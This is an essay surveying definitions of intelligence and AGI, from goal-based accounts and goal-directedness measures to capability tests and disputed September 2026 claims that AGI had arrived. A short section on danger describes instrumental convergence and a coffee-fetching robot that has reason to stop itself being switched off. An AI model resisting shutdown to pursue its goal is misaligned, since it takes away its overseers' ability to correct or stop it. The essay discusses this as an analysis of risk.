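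"Cross-domain" excludes specialists. In one of the exposition's examples, bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person who has watched both can build a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. This looks very much like abstraction, because the builder keeps the honeycomb's shape and drops the wax. But the definition counts it as intelligent because it produces a better dam, not because it is abstract.

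Yudkowsky's account includes the claim that an intelligent system has preferences of its own, since he ranks outcomes by those preferences. But the person who owns the switches could supply the ranking instead, and the calculation would then measure how well the machine served her.

### Something at stake

Bruiger accepts all three claims. In his view, things matter to an organism because its life depends on its surroundings and could end if they changed. He calls organisms autopoietic, meaning that their main product is themselves. A trainer can reward a dog with food because the dog already needs food. A number labelled "reward" doesn't matter to a computer in this way, because nothing happens to the computer if the number is low. Bruiger concludes that a machine without needs of its own is a tool, and that any intelligence it displays belongs to the people who designed or use it.

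This is hard to reconcile with machines that outperform their designers. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Garry Kasparov at chess, as their machine did in 1997, so its chess ability was not simply theirs. Bruiger compares intelligence with flight, and observes that birds and aeroplanes share both aerodynamics and the purpose of getting from place to place. But an aeroplane flies even though that purpose belongs to its pilot and passengers. The comparison therefore seems to support the measurement claim better than it supports the motivation claim.

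Bruiger's biological standard also includes too much. He defines biological intelligence as the ability to survive, and accepts that this makes all living things intelligent. Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nematode worms and shellfish can thrive with very simple strategies if their needs are simple and their surroundings stable. They call this the "Resilient Idiot" approach. Such animals have plenty at stake but show little sign of the abilities people usually call intelligence.

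The AI researcher Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. His *A General Theory of Intelligence* advises testers to check whether an adaptive system would achieve its goal if the future resembled its past experience, rather than whether it actually does. A squirrel that has always found nuts under a certain oak would pass this test by going back there, even if a gardener had raked up the nuts that morning. Wang thus needs a goal to say what the squirrel is adapting towards, but he doesn't measure its intelligence by how often it achieves that goal.

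Crosby and Shevlin think success should count for more than it does in Wang's definition. Bees navigate by landmarks, the sun, the polarisation of light and a record of their own movements, so they rarely run short of information. They get little credit for this under Wang's definition, although their navigation is impressive precisely because it leaves so little to chance. A composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed or dress himself adapts badly, but hardly anyone would call him unintelligent.

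Bennett (2025), in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang but refuses to separate goals from intelligence, because software does nothing by itself. It runs on hardware in an environment, which includes the people who decide whether it has succeeded. If f₁ is the software, f₂ the hardware and f₃ the environment, the outcome is f₃(f₂(f₁)), and changing f₂ or f₃ can turn success into failure even if f₁ stays the same. Bennett therefore considers it pointless to make claims about the intelligence of f₁ alone. He treats the whole system together and takes its purpose to be what it does. He considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more.

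Bennett is right that a program's success depends on its surroundings, and this explains why universal intelligence is so sensitive to the choice of reference machine. But if a system's purpose is whatever it does, then everything has a goal, and having one doesn't distinguish intelligent systems from anything else. Even a jammed coin sorter would have the purpose of being jammed. The definition can still rank systems by the range of tasks they complete. Bennett asks for more only of AGI, which he describes as an artificial scientist and says requires autonomy, agency and motives.

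### Being able and being willing

Suppose a child could solve most of Raven's matrices but has no interest in them, so she answers at random and scores badly. Most people would say that the test failed to measure her intelligence, not that she was less intelligent while taking it. If they are right, intelligence doesn't require motivation, at least not motivation to solve the puzzles in the test.

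The example of the bored child damages only the crudest form of the measurement claim. Someone who measures intelligence by success can measure the success the child would have if she tried, and human testing assumes something like this when people are asked to do their best. Universal intelligence doesn't include this condition, because it counts the reward an agent actually collects. The example doesn't affect the possession claim, because the child still has goals, which at the moment involve being outdoors.

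In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker made a more general case for separating intelligence from motivation. He argued that goals are extraneous to intelligence and that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In his view, people who fear that superintelligent machines would try to take over the world confuse the two because the intelligent beings they know best are humans, whose motives come from the competitive process of natural selection.

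However, Pinker had just defined intelligence as the ability to deploy novel means to attain a goal. He therefore accepts the measurement claim, as McCarthy does. He rejects the motivation claim, and probably the possession claim too, since a goal that is extraneous to the intelligence could come from somebody else. His definition still requires a goal, which can belong to anybody, although people sometimes quote him as if he had defined intelligence without one.

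The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals in another way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could have the goal of curing diseases or of counting blades of grass. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions, such as a system too simple to represent a complicated goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at working out how to reach goals.

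The thesis is compatible with all three claims because it concerns which goals an intelligent system has. Someone can believe that every intelligent system must have goals and care about them, and still think that those goals could be anything. Ruthenis holds such a view. Bruiger can't fully accept the thesis because he thinks that a truly autonomous system will be devoted to its own survival. Bennett notes that Legg and Hutter implicitly endorse the thesis by treating intelligence as separable from goals. Bennett rejects that separation because changing a system's body or surroundings would change both its purpose and how well it performs.

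The measurement claim remains plausible after these arguments, but the motivation claim looks weak. The possession claim is harder to judge because it isn't clear what counts as having a goal.

### What it takes to have a goal

Critics complain that "abstraction" is too vague to define intelligence, but "goal" may be just as vague. Marvin Minsky wrote in *Difference-Engines*, a chapter of *The Society of Mind* (1986), that people who talk about a goal "mix a thousand meanings in one word". Among other things, he wrote, they expect a goal-driven system to seem concerned with something that doesn't exist yet, and to remove, go round or exploit any obstacle that diverts it.

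Sutton borrows an illustration of this from the psychologist William James. An air bubble rises through water until an upside-down jar traps it, and it stays there. A frog in the same jar keeps trying different directions until it gets out. Both head for the surface, but only the frog varies its means while keeping its goal fixed. This test helps as long as the observer knows what the goal is. Someone who thought the bubble's goal was to settle at the highest point it could reach by moving upwards would conclude that it had succeeded.

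The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to decide such cases. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, she relies on what it is built to do, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring without knowing how it works. From the intentional stance, she works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predicts that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. This is how people play against chess computers. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires.

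In a short 2016 essay, Sutton used Dennett's idea to defend McCarthy's definition. He wrote that whether a system has a goal depends on the relationship between the system and an observer, and is not really a property of the system itself. A thermostat has a goal for a homeowner, who can best understand it as keeping the room at a steady temperature, but not for an engineer repairing it, who needs to know how the mechanism works. A weak chess player should think of a chess program as trying to checkmate her, while its programmer may do better to remember that it doesn't search very deeply. Sutton concluded that a system has a goal for a given observer if thinking about the results it produces is more useful to that observer than thinking about how it works.

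This makes "goal" easier to apply, but it has awkward consequences for the rest of Sutton's view. If intelligence requires a goal, and whether something has a goal depends on the observer, then so does whether it is intelligent. A thermostat would be slightly intelligent to someone who uses it but not to an engineer who understands its mechanism. Sutton also can't easily say, as he did to Patel, that language models have no goals. A person using a chatbot may well predict its next reply best by supposing that it is trying to answer her question, and by the standard of Sutton's own essay, the chatbot then has that goal in relation to her.

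In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky accepts a similar consequence. He allows an observer to take the intentional stance only if there is no better description that avoids talk of optimisation. For example, we don't need to say that a coin that always lands heads wants to do so. But he adds that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need the intentional stance for human beings, because it could follow their brains like the moving parts of a machine. If having goals depended on whether the observer needed the intentional stance, people would have no goals relative to this mind, and by the possession claim they would not be intelligent either.

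Dennett answered this kind of worry by imagining Martians who could predict everything people do from physics. He argued that they would still miss an objective pattern, which exists whether or not anyone needs it. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker placing an order for shares, but they wouldn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order. This is a reasonable defence of human goals, although a thermostat has such a pattern too, since many different movements of heat and metal would produce the same temperature.

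### Measuring goal-directedness

If the pattern is objective, someone ought to be able to measure it. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), based on Dennett's idea that goals are worth attributing when they help with prediction. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness. For a single decision, it is:

the largest value, over all q in Q, of the average of log₂ q(a) − log₂(1/n)

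- a is the action that the system actually takes, and n is the number of actions available to it.
- q is an imaginary policy for pursuing the supposed goal, and q(a) is the probability it gives to that action.
- Q is the set of policies to try. For each level of success that is possible, it contains the most random policy that achieves that level on average. The policies therefore range from aimless to as effective as possible, and none of them has any pattern that the goal doesn't require.

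The measure compares two predictions. The first comes from assuming that the system pursues the goal with some degree of competence, and the second from guessing blindly among the available actions. The score is the number of bits by which the first prediction beats the second.

Suppose the robot from the door game moves towards the door nine times out of ten. The policy that best predicts it also moves towards the door with probability 0.9, so the score for the goal "reach the door" is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53. For the colour game, where the right move depends on the walls, not the door, no policy in the set does better than a blind guess.

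| What the robot does | Score for "reach the door" | Score for the colour game |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the door | 1 bit | 0 |
| Moves towards the door nine times in ten | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

If the goal is unknown, a researcher can repeat the calculation for many possible goals and keep the highest score. The measure also gives zero for any outcome that the system can't affect, since every policy is then equally successful and the most random one is a blind guess. This parallels Sutton's objection to next-token prediction. A model that only predicts a fixed text can't be directed at what the text contains, though it can be directed at the accuracy of its predictions, because its outputs affect that.

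Calculating the score doesn't require deciding whether the robot wants to reach the door. Two people who agree on a description of the rooms and a list of goals will get the same score, but the score depends on what they agree on, just as a universal intelligence score depends on the choice of reference machine. If the list contains every conceivable goal, a robot that always turns left gets a full score for the goal of turning left. The score doesn't measure intelligence, because a coin sorter that puts every coin in the right one of eight slots scores 3 bits, three times as many as the robot that always finds the door.

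An earlier method avoids some of these results by testing whether a goal helps to describe a system's behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Shane Legg and colleagues, compares two kinds of description. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an agent chooses its outputs to achieve something. An observer gives each description an initial probability, then updates it as she watches the system, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in response to evidence. "Always turn left" is such a simple rule that adding a goal doesn't improve the description. A system that reaches the same place by a new route whenever someone moves the walls is easier to describe as an agent. But the observer has to supply the initial probabilities, and Orseau and colleagues call the result a subjective probability. They describe their definition of agency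 as *relative* in the paper's subtitle.

Both methods, then, still depend on an observer, but she has to write down her assumptions, so other people can dispute them or repeat the calculation with different ones. That is better than relying on a feeling that something is trying to do something. In this respect "goal" is similar to "abstraction", which people can make precise only by choosing variables, a language or something to predict.

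The more recent *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) came closer to the problem of the bored child. Tom Everitt and colleagues asked how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. They tested those abilities separately on parts of a task, such as gathering information or carrying out a plan, and estimated how well each model would do on the whole task if it used them fully. Most models did worse than estimated. Goal-directedness differed from performance and was fairly consistent across tasks, and encouraging prompts had only a moderate effect on it.

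This is good evidence that machines, like children, can have an ability without fully using it. But the method relies on the models having fully used their abilities on the separate parts. A child who doesn't care about Raven's matrices may not care about the practice questions either, and the tester would then underestimate what she can do.

### Does an intelligent machine have to be dangerous?

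Pinker's argument was always about whether intelligent machines are dangerous. If intelligence doesn't include wanting anything, it doesn't include wanting power, so a superintelligent machine need not try to dominate anyone. This is a convincing objection to the idea that intelligence *by itself* produces ambition.

Bostrom's worry doesn't depend on that idea. *The Superintelligent Will* combines the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence, the thesis that certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. To pursue these aims, a system needs a goal and the ability to plan for it, but not a desire for power. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch the coffee. It can't do so if somebody switches it off, so even this harmless goal gives it a reason to prevent that, although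 nobody designed it to value its own survival.

Pinker and Bostrom therefore disagree less about the definition of intelligence than it appears, since both separate it from any particular goal. Pinker finds this reassuring because intelligence alone won't make a machine hostile, but Bostrom is alarmed that it won't make one kind either. Even if intelligence requires no goals, people will give intelligent machines goals to get things done, as ARC Prize did with its games. The practical question is what a particular machine pursues and how persistently. MacDermott and colleagues wanted to measure goal-directedness partly because many fears about AI depend on it.

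Some definitions assume a link between intelligence and power. If intelligence is the power to steer the future, a much more intelligent system is, by definition, better able to shape events with the same resources. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* objects that real-world power comes more from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate than from clever scheming. A head of government, for example, has power because millions of people regard the government as legitimate. Whether a brilliant machine could gain such trust, or manage without it, is an empirical question, and a definition based on abstraction leaves it open.

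Bruiger thinks the danger comes from autonomy. A true agent, in his sense, would serve its own interests, and he doubts that anyone could keep it obedient, since even the most devoted slave has the goal of living. He recommends that engineers build powerful tools rather than agents. This is only possible if a tool can be generally intelligent, which Bruiger isn't sure about. Many developers would like to build a system that can accept any goal but has none of its own, and he suspects that such a system "may prove to be a contradiction in terms". If the motivation claim is false, as the example of the bored child suggests, it isn't a contradiction. But such a system could still be hard to build, or hard to keep free of its own goals once people give it long and difficult jobs.

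## Do tests of capability define intelligence better?

Many engineers prefer to list what a machine has to do and then test whether it can. A capability-based test of this kind counts a system as intelligent if it does the listed tasks, however it does them. Engineers can therefore judge a machine without defining abstraction, settling whether intelligence requires goals, or looking for a goal inside the machine. But someone still has to choose the tasks, and the people who have tried have produced very different lists.

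### Typing, working and making coffee

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with the imitation game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then says which is the person. The machine does well if the judge is often wrong.

Unlike Justice Stewart, the judge in Turing's test decides only which player is human, not which is intelligent, and somebody can check his answer afterwards. The test therefore isn't circular, but it measures resemblance to people, including their faults. In one of Turing's imagined conversations, the player takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gives an answer that is wrong by 100, whereas an instant, correct answer would show the judge that the player was a machine.

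In 2005 the computer scientist Nils Nilsson suggested that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do "the tasks for which humans get paid". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes this standard and also describes a test from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine goes into a random kitchen and makes a cup of coffee.

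An employer can judge work, and a guest can judge coffee, without a theory of intelligence. But some of the tasks people are paid for, such as sitting still for a painter, can be done better by an object with no intelligence, and a vending machine can make coffee. Wozniak's test is interesting only because the machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. If engineers spent ten years preparing a robot for every common kettle and cupboard, it might pass, and many people would conclude that the test had failed to measure intelligence. Presumably they had taken making coffee as a sign of something like adaptability.

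### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, takes this to mean that the system must cover a wide range of work, do it better than people, and do it largely by itself. It doesn't need consciousness, emotions or a humanlike way of thinking.

Under the charter's definition, the market determines which tasks count. Wages don't depend on anyone's view of intelligence, so the definition isn't circular. But two people applying it independently might still disagree about whether a machine qualifies, because "most" has several meanings. An economy might have 60 carers who each earn $20,000 a year and 40 programmers who each earn $50,000. A machine that outperformed all the programmers and none of the carers would do better than people at 62.5%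 of the work measured by wages, but only 40% measured by jobs. Goldfeder and colleagues add that nobody could finish the assessment, because the set of tasks keeps growing.

A bigger problem is that the market value of work doesn't measure the intelligence it requires. In 1800 most people worked on the land. A fleet of today's self-driving tractors and harvesters could have outperformed them at much of that work, and with enough attachments it might have met the definition. Nobody would call the fleet generally intelligent. The definition seems plausible now because so much paid work involves thinking, and that could change again if machines lower the price of thinking.

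OpenAI and Microsoft once made the arrival of AGI a trigger in their contract. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) mention a report that the two companies had considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. They object that the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. An advantage of a profit figure is that accountants can check it. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, the companies have since replaced the trigger with a fixed term, which is even easier to check but doesn't measure intelligence.

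### Google DeepMind's levels

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to avoid a single finishing line. Their *Levels of AGI* (2023) grades a system separately on how many kinds of task it can do and how well it does them. The second scale has five levels above "no AI":

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, which moved blocks in a simulated world |
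| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

To reach the same levels, a general system has to perform at them over a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at "Emerging AGI". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that they reserved "Competent AGI", the stage closest to what most people had meant by AGI, for systems that did not yet exist.

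Grading breadth and performance separately avoids the common mistake of confusing the two. Deep Blue was far better at chess than a chatbot of 2023 was at anything, but the chatbot was more general. Anyone who ranks both systems on a single scale has to decide how much weight to give chess.

The levels don't mention intelligence, so they aren't circular either. They do depend on a list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues left for others to write and update, and on a comparison group of people for each task. For writing English, the group is adults who are fluent and literate in English. If the list is long and varied, no human being would count as competent. A good nurse may be well above the median in nursing, but she probably can't translate Finnish, tune a piano or audit a bank, so she would be below the median skilled adult on most of the list, as would everybody else. If the list contains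 only things that nearly all adults do, ordinary people pass. The choice of list therefore determines whether people count as having general intelligence.

### Ten abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To avoid making up their own list, they adapted one from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century using factor analysis. In factor analysis, researchers give many tests to many people and see which scores rise and fall together. For example, if people who know a lot of words also tend to know a lot of facts, tests of vocabulary and general knowledge may reflect one broader ability.

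The resulting definition has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, and a score of 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | Weight | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 10% | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10% | 0% | 7% |
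| Working memory | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 10% | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 10% | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores of zero for memory storage came from questions like whether a model could recall a shopping list from earlier in the day, or the plot of a film the user had shown it the previous weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues thought this inability to store memories was perhaps the biggest obstacle to AGI.

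Abstraction counts for little in the scheme. Within on-the-spot reasoning, induction (discovering the rule behind something) is worth 4% of the total score and adaptation 1%. One adaptation test asks the solver to sort cards by an unstated rule, given only whether each attempt was right. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 percentage points for induction and none for adaptation. A machine that could do neither could still score 95%, though it wouldn't count as AGI.

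These figures are now out of date, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) covers later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but it uses a different set of 17 benchmarks, so its results don't continue the earlier scores. Anyone could in principle score a newer model, because Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, and expect people to do the grading themselves. Two graders may therefore disagree, and readers have to decide whose judgement is reasonable.

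*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* also objects to averaging the ten scores, because strengths can hide failures. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of 0, since neither has any long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system scoring 90% overall with no memory storage would suffer from a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

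Hendrycks and colleagues' definition isn't purely capability-based because, like Ngo, they also care about process. They worry about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. For example, a model without long-term memory can keep a whole project in its working memory, or look up a fact that it can't reliably recall. Even when a system produces the right result, they want to know whether it has the ability a person would use, partly because they expect the workaround to fail when a job takes weeks.

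### Who decides what goes on the list?

Factor analysis gives Hendrycks and colleagues a good answer to the charge of circularity. The groupings come from patterns in people's scores, and a statistician can find these without an opinion about who is bright. But the statistician can only analyse the tests that psychologists chose to give. They gave tests of vocabulary and mental rotation, not of how long people can hold their breath, because they already had some idea of what they were looking for. (This is the old difficulty with saying that intelligence is what the tests test.)

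Factor analysis also finds only abilities in which people differ. Every healthy adult knows that a cup still exists after somebody puts it in a cupboard, so a test of this would give everyone the same score and reveal no factor. A machine might still lack the ability. Hendrycks and colleagues test some abilities of this kind with common-sense questions, but they had to add those questions by judgement.

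Hendrycks and colleagues also left out six of the sixteen broad abilities in one version of the theory, including smell, touch and physical coordination, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). They explain that they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That is reasonable, but the distinction is their own and doesn't come from the theory. They also don't apply it very strictly, since their tests of speed include drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds.

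*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but arrives at a very different measure. Its four cognitive domains share half the weight, and a sensorimotor domain has the other half. A program with full marks in the cognitive domains but no ability to sense or move would score 50%. Under the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, lacking a body would lower its score little or not at all. The two schemes differ over whether intelligence includes sensing and moving, a question that psychologists' data can't settle.

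So the lists do rest on ideas about what takes intelligence, but this circularity needn't be vicious. As with gold, people can start from rough opinions and end with a standard that corrects some of them. A list is only a definition for people who would accept its results over their own opinions. Someone who accepted the charter's definition, for example, would have to count the tractors as intelligent. If a machine does everything on a list and the list's proponents respond that it obviously isn't intelligent, they were using a different definition.

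### The machine with all the answers

Even a perfect list wouldn't satisfy the philosopher Ned Block, who objected to defining intelligence by behaviour at all. He imagined a machine that plays the imitation game with a time limit, say an hour. Programmers write out every conversation that could fit into an hour and keep only those in which the machine's side makes sense. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches everything said so far and sends the next line. It never gives a foolish reply, but it only looks up replies, and Block thought it was no more intelligent than a toaster.

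One reply is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge chose from only 1,000 remarks at each of thirty turns, the table would need 1,000^30, or 10^90, entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. Block answered that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used the size of the table to defend the test. The whole table wouldn't fit in the universe, so any real machine that gets through a long enough conversation must have a more compact way of producing sensible replies. This makes the imitation game good evidence of intelligence. It also partly supports Block, because the defence relies on a limit on the machine's size, which is a fact about the machine and not about its behaviour.

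Others say that the conversations do show intelligence, but that it belongs to the programmers who wrote them. Block agreed, and objected to the test for that reason, because it was supposed to measure the machine's intelligence. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, said they would be happy with a table that worked.

Goldfeder and colleagues mention a different objection, that a machine could pass every test and still have no subjective experience. They set it aside because nobody could test it. Block's objection is testable, since an engineer could open the machine and find the lookup table.

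People can build simpler versions of Block's machine. If a test consists of 500 published questions, a table with 500 entries will pass it. Hendrycks and colleagues try to prevent this by describing tasks in general terms and advising testers to rephrase questions or use similar ones. They treat even a perfect score on a particular set of questions as necessary but usually not sufficient. This is good practice, but a tester who asks for new questions is again testing the ability to handle cases that weren't on the list.

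### Which human, and general compared with what?

Most of these tests compare machines with people. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in age, culture, schooling and the tools they have. He calls it "a sociological comparison". The phrase "well-educated adult" narrows the range, but not enough to fix a score. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything they test, which takes more than a college degree. Their tests include calculus, art history and judging musical notes, so many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of AGI.

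Majumdar thinks a claim about AGI is undefined until somebody specifies the tasks, how often each one comes up, how to score them and what resources the system may use. Suppose a machine must succeed at 90% of tasks to count as AGI, and it can do everything except read clock faces. It passes if clock faces make up 9% of the tasks and fails if they make up 11%. Majumdar proves more generally that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system stop qualifying as AGI. This is a problem for anyone who treats AGI as a strict threshold. It is less of a problem for Morris and colleagues, who could report that the machine is very general but can't read clock faces.

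Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further and deny that human ability is general. They argue that people seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. They conclude that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because it isn't difficult to write a program that plays far better.

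Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Neither standard is much use for a definition. Even very simple systems can be Turing-complete, so nearly everything might meet Hassabis's standard. Nothing would meet the standard of Goldfeder and colleagues, which is like refusing to call a cheetah fast because aeroplanes are faster. We can still use "general" as a comparative word. Nobody in this dispute denies that people can learn many more kinds of task than Deep Blue could.

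Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can fill gaps in human ability. They would measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks. This definition avoids calling human intelligence general, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important.

A third objection is that machines' abilities are too uneven for a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman insight with mistakes that hardly any person would make, sometimes in the same subject. They argue that combining such uneven abilities into one number requires choosing how much weight to give each, and that other, equally plausible weights will give a very different number.

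The published scores for GPT-5 show how much the total depends on the weight given to each ability. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 25% and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 25%, GPT-5 would score 82.5%. If the three kinds of memory each counted for 25% instead, it would score 37.5%. The official figure is 57%, and Hendrycks and colleagues agree that other weights could be reasonable.

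The weights don't affect their threshold for AGI, though, because a system with full marks in every ability scores 100% under any weighting. People who disagree about GPT-5's score can therefore still agree about what would count as AGI. But the threshold is still open to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's other complaint, that it takes one species as the standard. They point out that apes presumably have general intelligence although they are bad at spelling. Similarly, a machine that regularly discovered new physics but couldn't keep a beat would score below 100%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that odd failures like this don't by themselves show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent result on one kind of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show that a system has it.

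### September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report of the press briefing, where the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then welcomed the reporters to the AGI era. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer had any contractual effect and was now more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions.

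A week after the launch, the AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold, and that no test is generally accepted. The paper surveys proposals including the imitation game, the coffee and employment tests, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's anytime test and the Levels of AGI. It also covers a newer proposal by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who listed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality.

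The society's table lists only "Prior GPT evidence" for the imitation game and for the Lovelace test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't account for. The case for Astra on these two tests therefore rested on earlier models. The society also noted that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed aspects of general intelligence.

Astra's available results were uneven. Besides its high scores on ARC-AGI-3, it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. It scored only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which consists of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which 吴 considers closer to real office work. 吴 concludes that Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when a job is long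 and its aim is vague.

The AGI Society also warned against crediting one system with another's work. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model had produced the proposed proof and that Astra had then helped to formalise and check it.

These results aren't enough for a verdict under any of the three main definitions. The charter's definition requires a comparison with human workers, which a success rate alone doesn't provide. It also requires autonomy, and Huxiu reports that Astra could work alone for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but for only 70 minutes at 80%. Applying the Levels of AGI requires an agreed list of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition requires a score for each of ten abilities, and their website listed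 no score for Astra.

In a similar exercise, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* had already checked several definitions against the claim that the models of 2024 and 2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on performance could support the claim. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, Chollet's and the Levels of AGI did not support it, and the economic definition could not settle it without evidence that machines were replacing workers.

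Huxiu argues that the continuing disagreement is a sign that AGI hasn't arrived, since a machine that had crossed the line would end the argument. This doesn't follow if people disagree about where the line is. Astronomers, for example, argued over whether Pluto was a planet because they disagreed about what counts as a planet. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, thinks the "general" in AGI probably means that "there will never be a single test".

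Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived several years ago. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Like Morris and colleagues, he separates generality from level of performance. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but he counts them as general because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, though they had been trained only to predict the next word. He therefore sees Astra as an improvement on earlier AGIs rather than the first.

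Unlike Brockman and Huang, Agüera y Arcas names his criterion, but it is a low one, because a system meets it if it will attempt almost anything, whether or not it succeeds. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, calls the human level "an arbitrary point", which supports Agüera y Arcas's decision not to wait for it. But Goertzel also thinks Astra lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than we have and would learn much better than we do. No list of tasks can test for that without a record of what the machine needed in order to learn them.

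## Is "I know it when I see it" a fair charge?

The people who announced AGI in September 2026 named no test that a machine had passed, so they were asking everyone else to recognise it without one. Justice Stewart's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it", is an obvious retort. Writers on AI repeat the remark, but more often to concede that a definition is hard to give than to criticise someone for lacking one.

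### Who has used the phrase

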